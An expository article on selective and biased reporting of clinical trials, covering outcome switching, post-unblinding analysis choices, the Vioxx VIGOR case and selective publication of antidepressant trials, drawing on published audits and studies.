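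The COMPare project at Oxford tried to correct trial reports as they were published. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (*COMPare*, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and wrote to the journal whenever a paper contained an undeclared departure from the trial's plan. They accepted any declared change, whatever the reason.

They sent letters about 58 of the trials (87%), a figure that covers misreporting of secondary endpoints as well as main ones. Papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main endpoints but only 55% of the secondary ones, and they added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them.

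All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT reporting standard, which requires authors to explain changes to endpoints. They published 23 of the 58 letters. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all of theirs. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, though its papers had correctly reported 27 of 28 main endpoints.

### What registration reveals

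Goldacre and colleagues could do this work because most trials are now publicly registered. A registry entry lists the condition, the treatment, who may enrol, the planned number of patients, and the main and key secondary endpoints. Each entry is dated, and registries approved by the World Health Organization must keep a history of every change. A reader can therefore check what the sponsor planned before the first patient enrolled.

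One trial's registered main endpoint was "visual acuity" at six months, but the published paper reported how many people became short-sighted over three years. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) includes this example in its review of 89 articles that compared registrations with publications. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a main endpoint. In the articles that recorded the direction, 49% to 66% of discrepancies favoured a significant result.

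Researchers register nearly all trials that ethics committees approve, but they register some only after enrolment begins. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, 2025) followed 347 trials that committees in Britain, Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved in 2016. Researchers registered 94% of them, but only 85% before the first patient enrolled. Companies registered 92% of their trials before enrolment, compared with 77% for other sponsors. The share of unregistered trials had not fallen since 2012.

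Some fields are much worse. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* examined 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. Only 13 were registered in advance, and four of those reported a single main endpoint unchanged. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* found that the main endpoints in 27% of 466 papers did not match the registry at all. Only four papers gave a specific reason for a mismatch. In gastroenterology, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* identified 56 papers whose main endpoint differed from the one registered in advance, and in 32 of them the change favoured a significant result.

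A registry entry is also easy to edit, so a paper can match the latest version and still differ from the original plan. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined the full registry history of 1,746 trials completed at German university hospitals between 2009 and 2017. In 8% of them, someone had added, dropped, promoted or demoted a main endpoint in the registry after the trial began.

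In a random sample of 292 trials whose papers were also checked, 161 (55%) had changed a main endpoint at some point, counting small changes of wording or timing. Two of the 161 papers disclosed the change. Major changes affected 67 trials. In 54 of these, the paper differed from even the latest registry entry, so a reader could have found the change by comparing the two. In the other 13, the change was visible only in the registry's history.

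These dates give a rough idea of how much the firewall could help. Of all 1,746 trials, 66 had a major registry change between the first patient and the end of the trial, when a blinded sponsor could not have fitted the change to the results. Another 49 had one between completion and publication, when the sponsor may well have known the results. This division is approximate because the registry does not record when unblinding took place. It also does not show when researchers decided on a change that first appeared in the paper.

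Registration works only if someone checks the published paper against the registry entry. Holst and colleagues cite a survey in which only a minority of peer reviewers checked the entry. In one experiment, sending reviewers the registered details did not reduce discrepancies between the registry and the published paper. Holst and colleagues suggest that journals employ specialists to check each trial's history. Even with such checks, registration would not stop a sponsor from openly choosing a poor endpoint at the start.

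### Whether companies switch more often

Most of the evidence is against the idea that switching is mainly a company habit, despite the case of Study 329. In the Danish trials, 31 of the 56 funded only by industry (55%) had a major discrepancy, compared with 20 of the other 46 (43%). With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance. Chan and colleagues also found no link between the funder and how strongly a trial favoured its significant results.

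Trials without commercial money can be just as selective. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* describes a companion study by Chan's team, in which 42 of 48 government-funded trials (88%) had left out at least one measure of benefit. The figure for the Danish trials was 71%.

Studies based on registries had similar results. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) identified nine studies that compared funders. Eight found no significant difference, and one found fewer discrepancies in industry trials. In the larger 2023 review, which drew on 22 articles covering 2,623 studies, industry-funded studies were 0.61 to 0.91 times as likely as others to have a discrepancy. A small audit, *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, also found fewer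 important changes to main endpoints in industry trials, though it could not adjust for other differences between industry trials and the rest.

In the German data, main endpoints changed within the registry in 47% of industry trials but only 14% of others, and the gap remained after adjustment for features such as the trial's size and phase. Holst and colleagues think companies may be more careful to keep their entries up to date. That is plausible, since large companies have staff for this and many of the changes only added detail. But a company's paper can also match its registry entry because the company revised the entry first. Of the 89 articles in the 2023 review, only 29 clearly compared papers with the original entry, so some of industry's better record may come from such revisions. However, when Holst and colleagues compared papers with the latest entries, they found no significant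 difference by funder.

Outcome switching is therefore a poor explanation for industry's higher success rate, unless companies do it differently from other researchers. They may, because a company with a drug to sell has more to gain than a university from switching to a favorable outcome, and a single well-chosen switch can help more than several careless ones. Most of these studies would miss this difference because they count changes without comparing, by funder, whether the changes favored the treatment.

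## Analysing the data after unblinding

Suppose the heart-failure company reports the endpoint it registered. It still has to decide which patients to count, what to assume about those lost to follow-up, when to stop counting events and how to group side effects. Each decision usually has more than one defensible answer, and after unblinding the company can see which answer favours its pill before choosing one.

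### Which patients to count

An intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in the arm the computer assigned them to, even those who soon stopped taking the pill. An on-treatment analysis counts only what happened to patients while they were taking it. In this invented version of the trial, the two analyses lead to opposite conclusions.

| Patients counted | New pill: admitted or died | Old pill: admitted or died | Verdict |
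|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the arm | 436 of 2,000 (21.8%) | 366 of 2,000 (18.3%) | Old pill better, *p* = 0.006 |
| Only those who kept taking the pill | 196 of 1,400 (14.0%) | 306 of 1,800 (17.0%) | New pill better, *p* = 0.02 |

Suppose a new pill makes frail patients dizzy, so 600 people stop taking it, compared with 200 on the old pill. Frail patients are also the most likely to end up in hospital, and 240 of those 600 are hospitalised or die. If the company leaves everyone who stopped treatment out of the analysis, the remaining patients on the new pill will be fitter than those on the old one. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but it can't keep them alike if the company removes patients because of something that happened during treatment.

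On-treatment analyses have legitimate uses. A doctor may want to know how well a drug works in people who take it, and most side effects occur during treatment. In a non-inferiority trial, patients who stop taking either drug make the two arms look more similar, so an intention-to-treat analysis can favour the company's drug more than an on-treatment analysis does. Because a company could defend either choice, it matters whether the company chooses before or after unblinding.

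### Missing patients, dates and labels

Some patients move away or stop answering the phone. Suppose the company loses touch with 120 patients on the new pill and 40 on the old one. Among the rest, 320 of 1,880 on the new pill were admitted or died (17.0%), against 392 of 1,960 on the old (20.0%), and *p* is about 0.02. If the missing patients fared like everyone else in their arm, the new pill did better. But if half of the 120 left because they were getting worse and were later admitted or died, the new pill's rate rises to 19.0%. With the old pill still at 20.0%, *p* is about 0.4. Nobody can check which assumption is right without the missing data.

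Censoring means ceasing to count a patient's events after a set point, such as two weeks after the last pill. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) describe how much this mattered in Merck's trials of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In one analysis, the death rate on rofecoxib was about three times the rate on placebo (hazard ratio 2.99, 95% interval 1.55 to 5.77). Merck did not give the FDA that analysis or publish it in good time. Its July 2001 report to the agency instead gave on-treatment figures of 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on rofecoxib and 17 among 1,075 on placebo.

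A standard test on those two figures gives *p* of about 0.07, so the difference the agency saw might have been chance. The report apparently left out deaths more than 14 days after a patient stopped the drug, according to Medical Xpress (2008). A patient who felt ill, stopped taking rofecoxib and died three weeks later would not have counted. One of the trials, protocol 078, had no monitoring committee.

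A company can hide a harm by how it groups side effects, even if it reports every case. Suppose 30 patients on the new heart-failure pill lose consciousness, against 15 on the old one, which gives *p* of about 0.025. If the company divides these cases equally among "fainting", "collapse" and "loss of consciousness", each label has 10 cases against 5, with *p* of about 0.2, and none of the three rows stands out in a long table.

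A company may be tempted to search subgroups of patients for a success. If it tests a useless pill in ten separate subgroups, it has a 22% chance of at least one false success, the same as if it tested ten independent endpoints.

### Who does the analysis

Company statisticians do much of the analysis. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports who analysed the data in 600 highly cited trials. Industry funded at least part of 409 trials (68%), and industry analysts took part in 280 (47%). In 125 trials (21%), only industry analysts analysed the data. Readers could easily miss the companies' role, because the first author worked for a company in fewer than 5% of the trials.

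It is less clear that company analysts produce more favourable findings. Among the industry-funded trials, conclusions favoured the sponsor in 93% of those that only company analysts had handled and 87% of the others. The odds ratio was 1.8, with an interval from 0.9 to 3.9, so the difference could be due to chance. The comparison was also a weak test, because many of the other trials had company analysts working alongside academics, and because conclusions were favourable in 89% of trials overall, which left little room for a difference.

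*Academic vs. industry-sponsored trials* summarises a 2018 survey by Rasmussen and colleagues, in which academics who worked on company trials described the cooperation as beneficial, although some reported a loss of academic freedom. Their disagreements with companies mostly concerned design and reporting. That could mean that analysis causes less trouble, or that academics see too little of it to object.

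Readers of a published trial often can't tell what the funder did. In *Funder and authors' financial conflicts of interest information in trial publications*, Broager, Faltinsen and colleagues examined 200 papers on drug and device trials from 2022 and found that 58% did not describe the funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting.

### What the VIGOR committee saw

VIGOR, the best-known trial of rofecoxib, is a harder case than the Alzheimer's trials because it had a monitoring committee. From January 1999, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck hoped to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021), a highly critical history of the trial, reports that serious upper-gut problems were about half as common with rofecoxib.

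In *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), its briefing for a meeting of the agency's advisers, Merck said it had not planned to analyse heart attacks and strokes in VIGOR on their own. It said it had intended to pool them with those from its other trials because one trial would have too few for a detailed analysis.

According to National Public Radio's *Timeline* (2007), the committee saw at its first meeting, in October 1999, that rofecoxib was causing fewer ulcers and bleeds. By November, 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The minutes record that "while the trends are disconcerting, the numbers of events are small". The committee voted to continue and to meet again in a month. In December the risk was still twice as high on rofecoxib, and the committee again voted to continue, but told Merck to draw up a plan for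 analysing the heart problems before the trial ended.

If the two drugs had carried the same risk, a split as uneven as 79 to 41 would have occurred by chance less than once in 1,000 trials. That would satisfy even the Peto rule for stopping a trial early because a drug works, and committees usually need less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. But the members were looking at many kinds of harm at once, and they had good evidence that rofecoxib was preventing bleeds.

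The members said they could not tell whether rofecoxib was harming the heart or naproxen, the comparator, was protecting it, as low-dose aspirin does. An FDA reviewer later noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the second explanation. The distinction hardly mattered for patients in the trial, because those on rofecoxib had twice the risk of those on naproxen either way, but it mattered a great deal for everyone else, since a drug that fails to protect the heart is much less alarming than one that damages it.

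A placebo arm would have answered the question. Karha and Topol describe Merck's later APPROVe trial, which gave rofecoxib or a placebo to 2,600 people who had had colon polyps. Nissen (2006) reports in *ADAPT* that the trial's monitoring committee saw a significant increase in heart problems and recommended stopping, and that Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. The VIGOR committee had to interpret a comparison chosen by the sponsor, which made a real danger easier to explain away.

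VIGOR is also a poor test of what a properly independent committee can do. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006), a blog's account of National Public Radio's reporting, describes a Merck employee who attended all the meetings, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. The committee's chair, Michael Weinblatt, owned about $73,000 of Merck stock with his wife. While some patients were still taking their pills, he also signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days at $5,000 a day. Weinblatt replied that he had used independent medical judgement throughout and that the committee had finished its task by the time he signed. Merck's lawyer said the employee's presence had not stifled discussion. Under the FDA's current advice, the employee would have left before the closed session, and Weinblatt could not have served while holding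 the stock.

### A separate date for heart attacks

Merck at first resisted the committee's request for an analysis plan, preferring to wait and combine VIGOR with other studies, but Weinblatt insisted. In February 2000 they agreed that the main analysis would include heart problems reported by 10 February, although the last patients did not finish until 17 March. The cutoff for stomach problems was later.

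Accounts differ on who chose the date and how large the gap was. According to National Public Radio, Merck proposed the date and Weinblatt accepted it. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's authors, told Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that the committee had set it and that the two dates were about two weeks apart. The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the trial, put the gap at a month.

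Three patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks after the cutoff date for counting them, and none on naproxen did. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, published the figures with and without these three heart attacks. They measured follow-up in person-years, so two patients followed for six months each add up to one person-year.

| Heart attacks in VIGOR | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Risk with rofecoxib relative to naproxen (95% interval) |
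|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 February 2000 | 17 in 2,315 person-years | 4 in 2,316 person-years | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) |
| Whole trial | 20 in 2,698 person-years | 4 in 2,699 person-years | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |

The early cut-off date removed about 14% of the follow-up. Heart attacks on rofecoxib occurred at almost the same rate in the removed period as before it, about 0.8 per 100 person-years compared with 0.7. An early cut-off that applies to both arms does not necessarily distort the ratio between them, and here it changed the ratio only modestly, but it does distort a comparison of benefits with harms. A doctor who weighs the bleeds that rofecoxib prevented against the heart attacks it caused will be too generous to the drug if the bleeds had longer to accumulate.

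### The paper and the dispute over it

Merck received the results in March 2000. It announced the difference in heart problems that month and informed the FDA. In May, the company and its academic co-authors sent the journal their paper, which included 17 of the 20 heart attacks. A Merck memo of 5 July mentioned the other three. The authors revised the manuscript twice after that without adding them. Merck reported them to the FDA in October, and the paper appeared in November.

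The paper reported heart attacks briefly and in odd terms. It gave the risk of stomach problems with rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but reversed the ratio for heart attacks, describing them as less common with naproxen (0.1% against 0.4%, a relative risk of 0.2). Berman thinks there was no good reason for this and that it hid a risk up to five times as high with rofecoxib. The paper then suggested, without citing evidence, that naproxen protected the heart.

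The three missing heart attacks would not have changed the ratio at the precision the authors used, since 4/17 (0.24) and 4/20 (0.20) both round to 0.2. The omission had more effect among patients whose medical history did not call for aspirin, who were the great majority and whom the authors analysed separately. By the cut-off, this group had 9 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, a ratio of 2.25. All three missing cases were in this group and would have raised the ratio to 3.00. Neither ratio is statistically significant, but the lower one made it easier to believe that rofecoxib was risky only for people with existing heart trouble. Curfman and colleagues called that conclusion misleading.

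The choice of category mattered more than the cut-off. Merck's 2005 briefing gives the final counts. The two arms had almost the same follow-up, so the ratios are easy to compare.

| Events from blood clots, whole trial | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, as the trial's doctors reported them | 64 | 32 | 2.0 |
| All, after a blinded expert panel had confirmed them | 45 | 19 | 2.4 |
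| Confirmed heart events | 28 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Heart attacks only | 20 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Confirmed strokes and mini-strokes | 11 | 8 | 1.4 |

A company could truthfully quote 1.4 or 2.0 to reassure doctors, and a lawyer suing it could truthfully quote 5.0. The paper reported the most striking result, for heart attacks, only as rounded percentages and an inverted ratio. It omitted the total for all clots, which would have made the gap harder to dismiss as chance.

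The journal's editors learned of the three heart attacks in 2001, when the FDA published fuller data. They assumed the authors had heard about the attacks too late to include them. In November 2005, lawyers in the Vioxx litigation showed the journal the July memo, which proved that at least two authors had known about the attacks four and a half months before publication. The editors issued their expression of concern the next month. They added that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before submission.

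According to MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, Merck answered that the paper "fairly and accurately described the results" and that the three events came after a cut-off set in advance. The authors refused to issue a correction. Schnitzer said that the deleted table had been empty and that researchers must not change their rules after a trial ends. He argued that a risk four times as high is essentially the same as one five times as high. Merck published an investigation, commissioned by its board, which found that senior managers had acted with integrity. In the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, a securities lawyer said that no other conclusion could be expected from a company's own counsel.

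Schnitzer is right about the arithmetic. Keeping to a cut-off is also good practice, but the cut-off applies to the main analysis, and authors can still report later events in a sentence. The editors made roughly this point when they told Pharmaceutical Executive that authors must report even unexpected harms if they matter to patients. The journal shares the blame, though, because its reviewers could see the inverted ratio and the unsupported theory about naproxen, and could have asked for the number of heart attacks.

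### What the committee could have prevented

In December 1999 the VIGOR committee could have recommended stopping the trial, or telling patients and their doctors about the heart problems. Several experts interviewed by National Public Radio thought, with hindsight, that the trial should have stopped. The committee could also have insisted on a single cut-off date for benefits and harms. These were failures of monitoring, and a more independent committee might well have avoided them.

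The committee had no part in writing the paper, inverting the ratio or leaving out the three heart attacks. In one respect it had done its job well, because VIGOR would have had no separate analysis of heart problems without its request.

APPROVe shows the same division more clearly because its committee got the trial stopped. The trial's authors wrote in their 2005 paper that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. Many of the people suing Merck had taken the drug for less time. In 2006 the journal corrected the paper because the authors had misdescribed the statistical test behind their analysis of risk over time. According to NEJM Clinician (2006), the journal's statistical consultant wrote that the data could not show that a shorter course was safe.

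### Fixing the analysis in advance

One endpoint can be analysed in 24 ways if there are two ways of defining which patients to include, three ways of handling missing data, two cut-off dates and two ways of grouping events. The results would tend to agree, so the company has far fewer than 24 independent chances of success, but in a close trial one favourable result may be enough. A statistical analysis plan that specifies a single combination before unblinding removes the choice. In the invented trial, a company that had committed to counting every patient would have had to report that its pill did worse.

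A plan protects against bias only if its writers do not know which choice will help them. Merck correctly called the VIGOR cut-off prespecified, since the company had agreed to it before receiving the results. But the monitoring committee had already seen the risk double, and a Merck statistician had helped its chair draft the letter asking for the analysis, so at least one person at the company had reason to suspect what counting events for longer would show.

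A sponsor can also learn from earlier trials which analysis will suit it. If the heart-failure pill made frail patients dizzy in a study of 300 people and they dropped out, the company knows that frail patients will probably drop out of the next trial too. It can then write an on-treatment analysis into the plan years ahead without breaking any rule.

Analysis plans are also weakest on harms, because nobody can list every side effect beforehand. Even when a company suspects a particular harm, its plan may not include a separate analysis of it, as with heart attacks in VIGOR.

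Readers can now find the analysis plans of most prominent trials. In the survey of 600 trials, 74% had an accessible plan, including 86% of those funded only by industry. According to the survey, plans publicly registered before the trial are uncommon, and researchers often depart from their planned methods without explanation. Trials with an accessible plan reached conclusions favouring the sponsor about as often as those without one (89% and 88%). Plans may still be useful, because a plan could make a result more trustworthy without making it less favourable.

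### Letting others check the analysis

Regulators have the best chance of catching a selective analysis before more patients take the drug. FDA reviewers had VIGOR's full data, and their analysis suggested that the gap in heart problems widened after eight months of treatment. Merck ran four kinds of test on the same data and found no significant change over time, though it admitted that the tests had limited power. The disagreement mattered because an average over the trial might understate the danger to patients who expected to take the drug for years.

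A regulator can only reanalyse what the company submits. In the Alzheimer's trials, the FDA received the on-treatment death figures and did not question the safety data until December 2001. A good analysis also does not guarantee quick action. The agency put VIGOR's complete results on its website in February 2001, and rofecoxib stayed on sale for more than three and a half years after that.

In August 2001 three outside cardiologists, Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, used the FDA's published figures to cast serious doubt on the theory that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. Their paper and the reanalysis of Study 329 are good evidence that open data can correct a published account.

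Outside analysts can have conflicts of interest too. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner* announced a later reanalysis of rofecoxib trials, and all of its authors had been paid consultants for people suing Merck. That is a reason to open the data to more than one team, though it doesn't make their analysis wrong.

Such access is still rare. Researchers in 371 of the 600 highly cited trials promised to share data, but outsiders could already obtain the data from only 16. Only one of those 16 was among the 303 trials funded solely by industry. Three of the 600 trials had made both data and analysis code available. Some companies have a fair reason to delay, such as a pending application for approval, and in 45 trials release depended on such an application. But an independent check would be most useful while the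 application is pending.

The survey favours having academics control the analysis of influential trials. This would at least stop the company from choosing among results in private. However, the survey's figures only weakly suggest that the conclusions would differ, and an academic who depends on the company for the next trial may not be much freer than an employee.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* more modestly asks authors to disclose the choices. Its checklist says they should state where readers can find the protocol, the full analysis plan, the patient data and the code, and what part the funder played in the analysis. They should also report whom they counted and in which arm, what they assumed about missing data, whether they planned each subgroup beforehand, and any departure from the plan. For side effects, they should say who grouped them and whether that person was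 blinded. They should give the dates of follow-up for both benefits and harms. If VIGOR's authors had followed these rules in 2000, readers could have seen that the count of heart attacks stopped early.

The checklist is too new for anyone to know whether it changes what authors do, but earlier versions did not prevent the undeclared changes to outcomes that Goldacre and colleagues found. Some of the missing information would be quick to supply. Broager and colleagues searched registries and websites for the funding details that 133 papers had left out, and found all the missing details for 64 of them, in a median of 13 minutes per trial.

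## Publishing some results and not others

Once the heart-failure company has analysed its trial, it decides what doctors will read about the results. It can leave the trial unpublished, or delay publishing a bad result until it would do the company little damage, for instance after the pill's patent has expired. It can publish a good result several times, so that one trial looks like three. It can also spin a weak result by describing it as a success.

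Selective publication normally happens after the monitoring committee's last meeting. Good monitoring can even make it easier for a company to withhold a result. If the committee recommends stopping a trial because the pill is unlikely to work, the company can follow that advice and end up with a disappointing result that few outsiders know about.

### Sound trials, wrong average

Suppose the company runs four trials of the pill, all the same size. Researchers often express a drug's effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The trials find effects of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.225. If the company publishes only the best two, readers will find an average of 0.4, which is 78% too high.

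This can happen without anyone changing a number, and both papers could be accurate accounts of well-run trials. If each trial had its own monitoring committee, none would notice the problem, because each would see only its own trial.

The other tactics also distort the average. If the company publishes the best trial twice and readers mistake the two papers for separate trials, the average becomes 0.43. If it publishes the best three trials, the average should be 0.30, but it rises to 0.37 if the third paper leads with a secondary measure, on which the pill scored 0.3, instead of the primary measure, on which it scored 0.1. Delaying the two weaker trials keeps the average at 0.4 until they appear.

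### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

To measure how much is missing, researchers need a list of trials that doesn't depend on publication, and drug regulators have one. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. It must then report the results using the methods it planned and submit the raw data.

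In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. For the older drugs, they relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched for a journal article on each trial, and wrote to the manufacturer if they couldn't find one.

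The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, 24 negative, and 12 neither positive nor clearly negative. Turner and colleagues called these 12 questionable. Some fell into this group because the drug missed the main endpoint but did well on several secondary ones.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
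|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 successes (94%), while the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). Missing trials and spin contributed about equally to the difference. Leaving out 23 trials raised the success rate, by the FDA's judgment, from 51% to 73% (37 of 51). Eleven misleading papers then raised it to 94% by presenting their trials as successes.

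In all 11 of those papers, the drug had missed the main endpoint in its protocol, and the authors presented a different, favourable result as if it were the main one. Two gave the planned result less prominence, and nine left it out.

The same two steps inflated the effect sizes. In the FDA's data, the average effect was 0.31 standard deviations across all 74 trials and 0.37 across the trials that reached a journal. The journal articles gave 0.41. So about 0.06 of the inflation came from missing trials and 0.04 from the way authors reported the published ones. In total, the journals overstated the effect by 32%, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

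The missing trials made the 12 drugs look more effective than they were, but each drug still did better than a placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled all of its trials. The FDA had seen all the trials before it approved the drugs, but doctors, patients and anyone who reviewed the literature were misled.

Some of the counting required judgement. Few articles named a main endpoint, so the researchers used the first comparison with the placebo that appeared in the results. They also ignored articles that combined several trials, so some of the 23 trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in those articles.

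The study could not show whether companies had held back the weaker trials or journals had rejected them. Rejection could explain why a trial was not published, but it is a poor explanation for why nine published articles omitted the primary outcome specified in their protocols.

### Newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The 30 trials included 13,747 patients, and the FDA again judged half of the trials positive.

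All 15 positive trials in the newer group were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published in agreement with the FDA's assessment, six were not published, and two were published together in a single favourable article. In the older group, only 3 of 36 trials that were not positive (8%) were published accurately, or 4 of 37 (11%) by the later study's count. Of the 24 newer trials published in a journal, 17 (71%) were presented as positive, compared with 94% of the older ones.

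The average effect of the newer drugs was 0.29 in journals, compared with 0.24 in the FDA's data. The inflation had halved from 0.10 to 0.05, or fallen from 32% to about 21% of the FDA figure. It disappeared when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. This offers limited reassurance, because the FDA approves the doses that succeed in trials, and companies publish successful results anyway.

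The two failed trials published in one article show that spin can persist even when other reporting practices improve. Both tested the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. The article pooled them and handled dropouts by a different method from the planned one, which produced a significant benefit. With the planned method, the pooled effect is 0.10 and could easily be chance (*p* = 0.27). The article reported the separate, non-significant results five pages into the results section and omitted them from the abstract.

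The remaining problems involved only two of the four drugs. Five of the six missing trials tested vilazodone, and the sixth tested desvenlafaxine. For the two drugs the FDA approved in 2013, every trial was published accurately. Turner and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the 2005 registration rules and the 2007 US reporting law, but they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced it without new rules. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and a company might find a larger trial harder to leave unpublished.

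Antidepressants may be an extreme case. The 2022 paper cites research that found a weaker form of the same bias in drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) covers new drugs from many specialities that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002. *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting* (2008), a commentary on the study, reports that about a quarter of the trials were unpublished, mostly those with unfavourable results, and that the articles on the rest left out about a quarter of the main endpoints. Where an article and the FDA's file disagreed, the article nearly always favoured the new drug.

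### One trial, five publications

Four employees of Sweden's drug regulator compared its files with the published literature in *Evidence b(i)ased medicine* (Melander, Ahlqvist-Rastad and colleagues, 2003). They examined 42 placebo-controlled trials of five antidepressants approved in Sweden between 1989 and 1994. Companies had to submit every trial they had carried out, so the files should have been complete.

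Half of the 42 trials had each contributed to at least two publications, and three had each contributed to five. For one drug, two groups of trials each appeared in three pooled articles that did not refer to one another. The authors' names changed from article to article and the results differed slightly, so a reader could easily have mistaken the articles for separate research. For another drug, an article was presented as a new analysis of an earlier one that had pooled eight trials, but it covered only five and did not mention leaving out the other three.

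Trials with good results were also much more likely to be published separately. Of the 21 trials in which the drug significantly beat the placebo, 19 had their own article, compared with 6 of the other 21. Four trials never appeared in any form, and all four had non-significant results.

Repeated publication did little harm to the overall estimates. Melander and colleagues pooled the published results once after removing every duplicate and once after removing only those a careful reader could have recognised, and the answers were almost the same. Many of the repeated articles pooled weak trials with strong ones, which may be why counting them twice made little difference. A doctor who only counted the articles supporting a drug could still have been too impressed by it.

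The main cause of bias was the choice of analysis. The companies had given the regulator both intention-to-treat analyses and per-protocol analyses, which count only patients who followed the trial's plan. Only 24% of the articles on single trials included the intention-to-treat result, which was usually less favourable to the drug. In the most extreme case, the published response rate was 51 percentage points higher with the drug than with the placebo, while the intention-to-treat analysis showed no difference.

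The bias also varied from drug to drug. One drug had only a marginal effect in the full data but looked about as good as most of its rivals in print. Another looked much better than the rest in print but not in the full data. Doctors could still have picked the best drug from the published papers if every company had exaggerated equally, but the uneven bias made those papers a poor guide even to that.

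### When the conclusion outruns the result

Readers can't examine an unpublished trial, but they can sometimes detect spin in a published one by comparing its numbers with its conclusion. In *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003), Als-Nielsen and colleagues made that comparison for 370 drug trials from 25 meta-analyses in Cochrane reviews. For each trial, they recorded whether its authors recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice.

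| Who funded the trial | Share recommending the new drug |
|---|---|
| Non-profit organisations | 16% |
| Not reported | 30% |
| Both kinds | 35% |
| For-profit organisations | 51% |

The odds of a recommendation were therefore about 5.5 times as high with for-profit funding as with non-profit funding (51/49 divided by 16/84). The odds ratio was still 5.3 (95% interval 2.0 to 14.4) after the researchers adjusted for the drugs' effectiveness and side effects, and for the trial's size, quality, comparator and date. If the companies' drugs had been recommended more often because they worked better or had fewer side effects, this adjustment would have brought the ratio much closer to 1.

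Given similar evidence, authors with company funding were much more likely to recommend the drug. This fits the Cochrane finding that conclusions match results less often in industry studies. But the comparison can't show which group judged the evidence better. Researchers with public funding may be too cautious about new drugs, and a drug can have advantages besides its main effect and side effects, such as fewer daily doses. The interval is also wide, so the true ratio could be as low as 2.

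### Universities leave more trials unreported

Universities and hospitals also leave trials unpublished, and on recent figures their record is worse than that of companies. Among trials that finished in France in 2021, 69% of those in the private sector had results in a public registry within three years, compared with 21% in the public sector, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia* found results in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov for 48% of completed industry trials and 4% of the others. *Phase IV Drug Trials With a Canadian Site*, a survey of 864 trials of drugs already on sale, found that industry-funded trials were published more often and sooner.

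Endpoints News' *Pharma companies outperform institutions in European clinical trial reporting* described an Oxford audit of an older European registry. The audit found that only 49.5% of 7,274 trials with results due had posted them, and that companies did better than universities, charities and hospitals.

Some universities post results more often than they used to. Stanford posted summary results within two years for 3% of trials that finished between 2007 and 2010, and for 39% of those that finished between 2014 and 2017. Across six California universities, the figures for 2014 to 2017 ranged from 22% to 41% (*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*).

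Registry counts can miss results that exist elsewhere. *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center* covers 93 trials at Rennes University Hospital. An automatic French monitoring service found results for 10 of them. The researchers found the main results of 36 (39%) when they searched by hand and contacted the doctors in charge. The most common reason doctors gave for not reporting results was lack of time.

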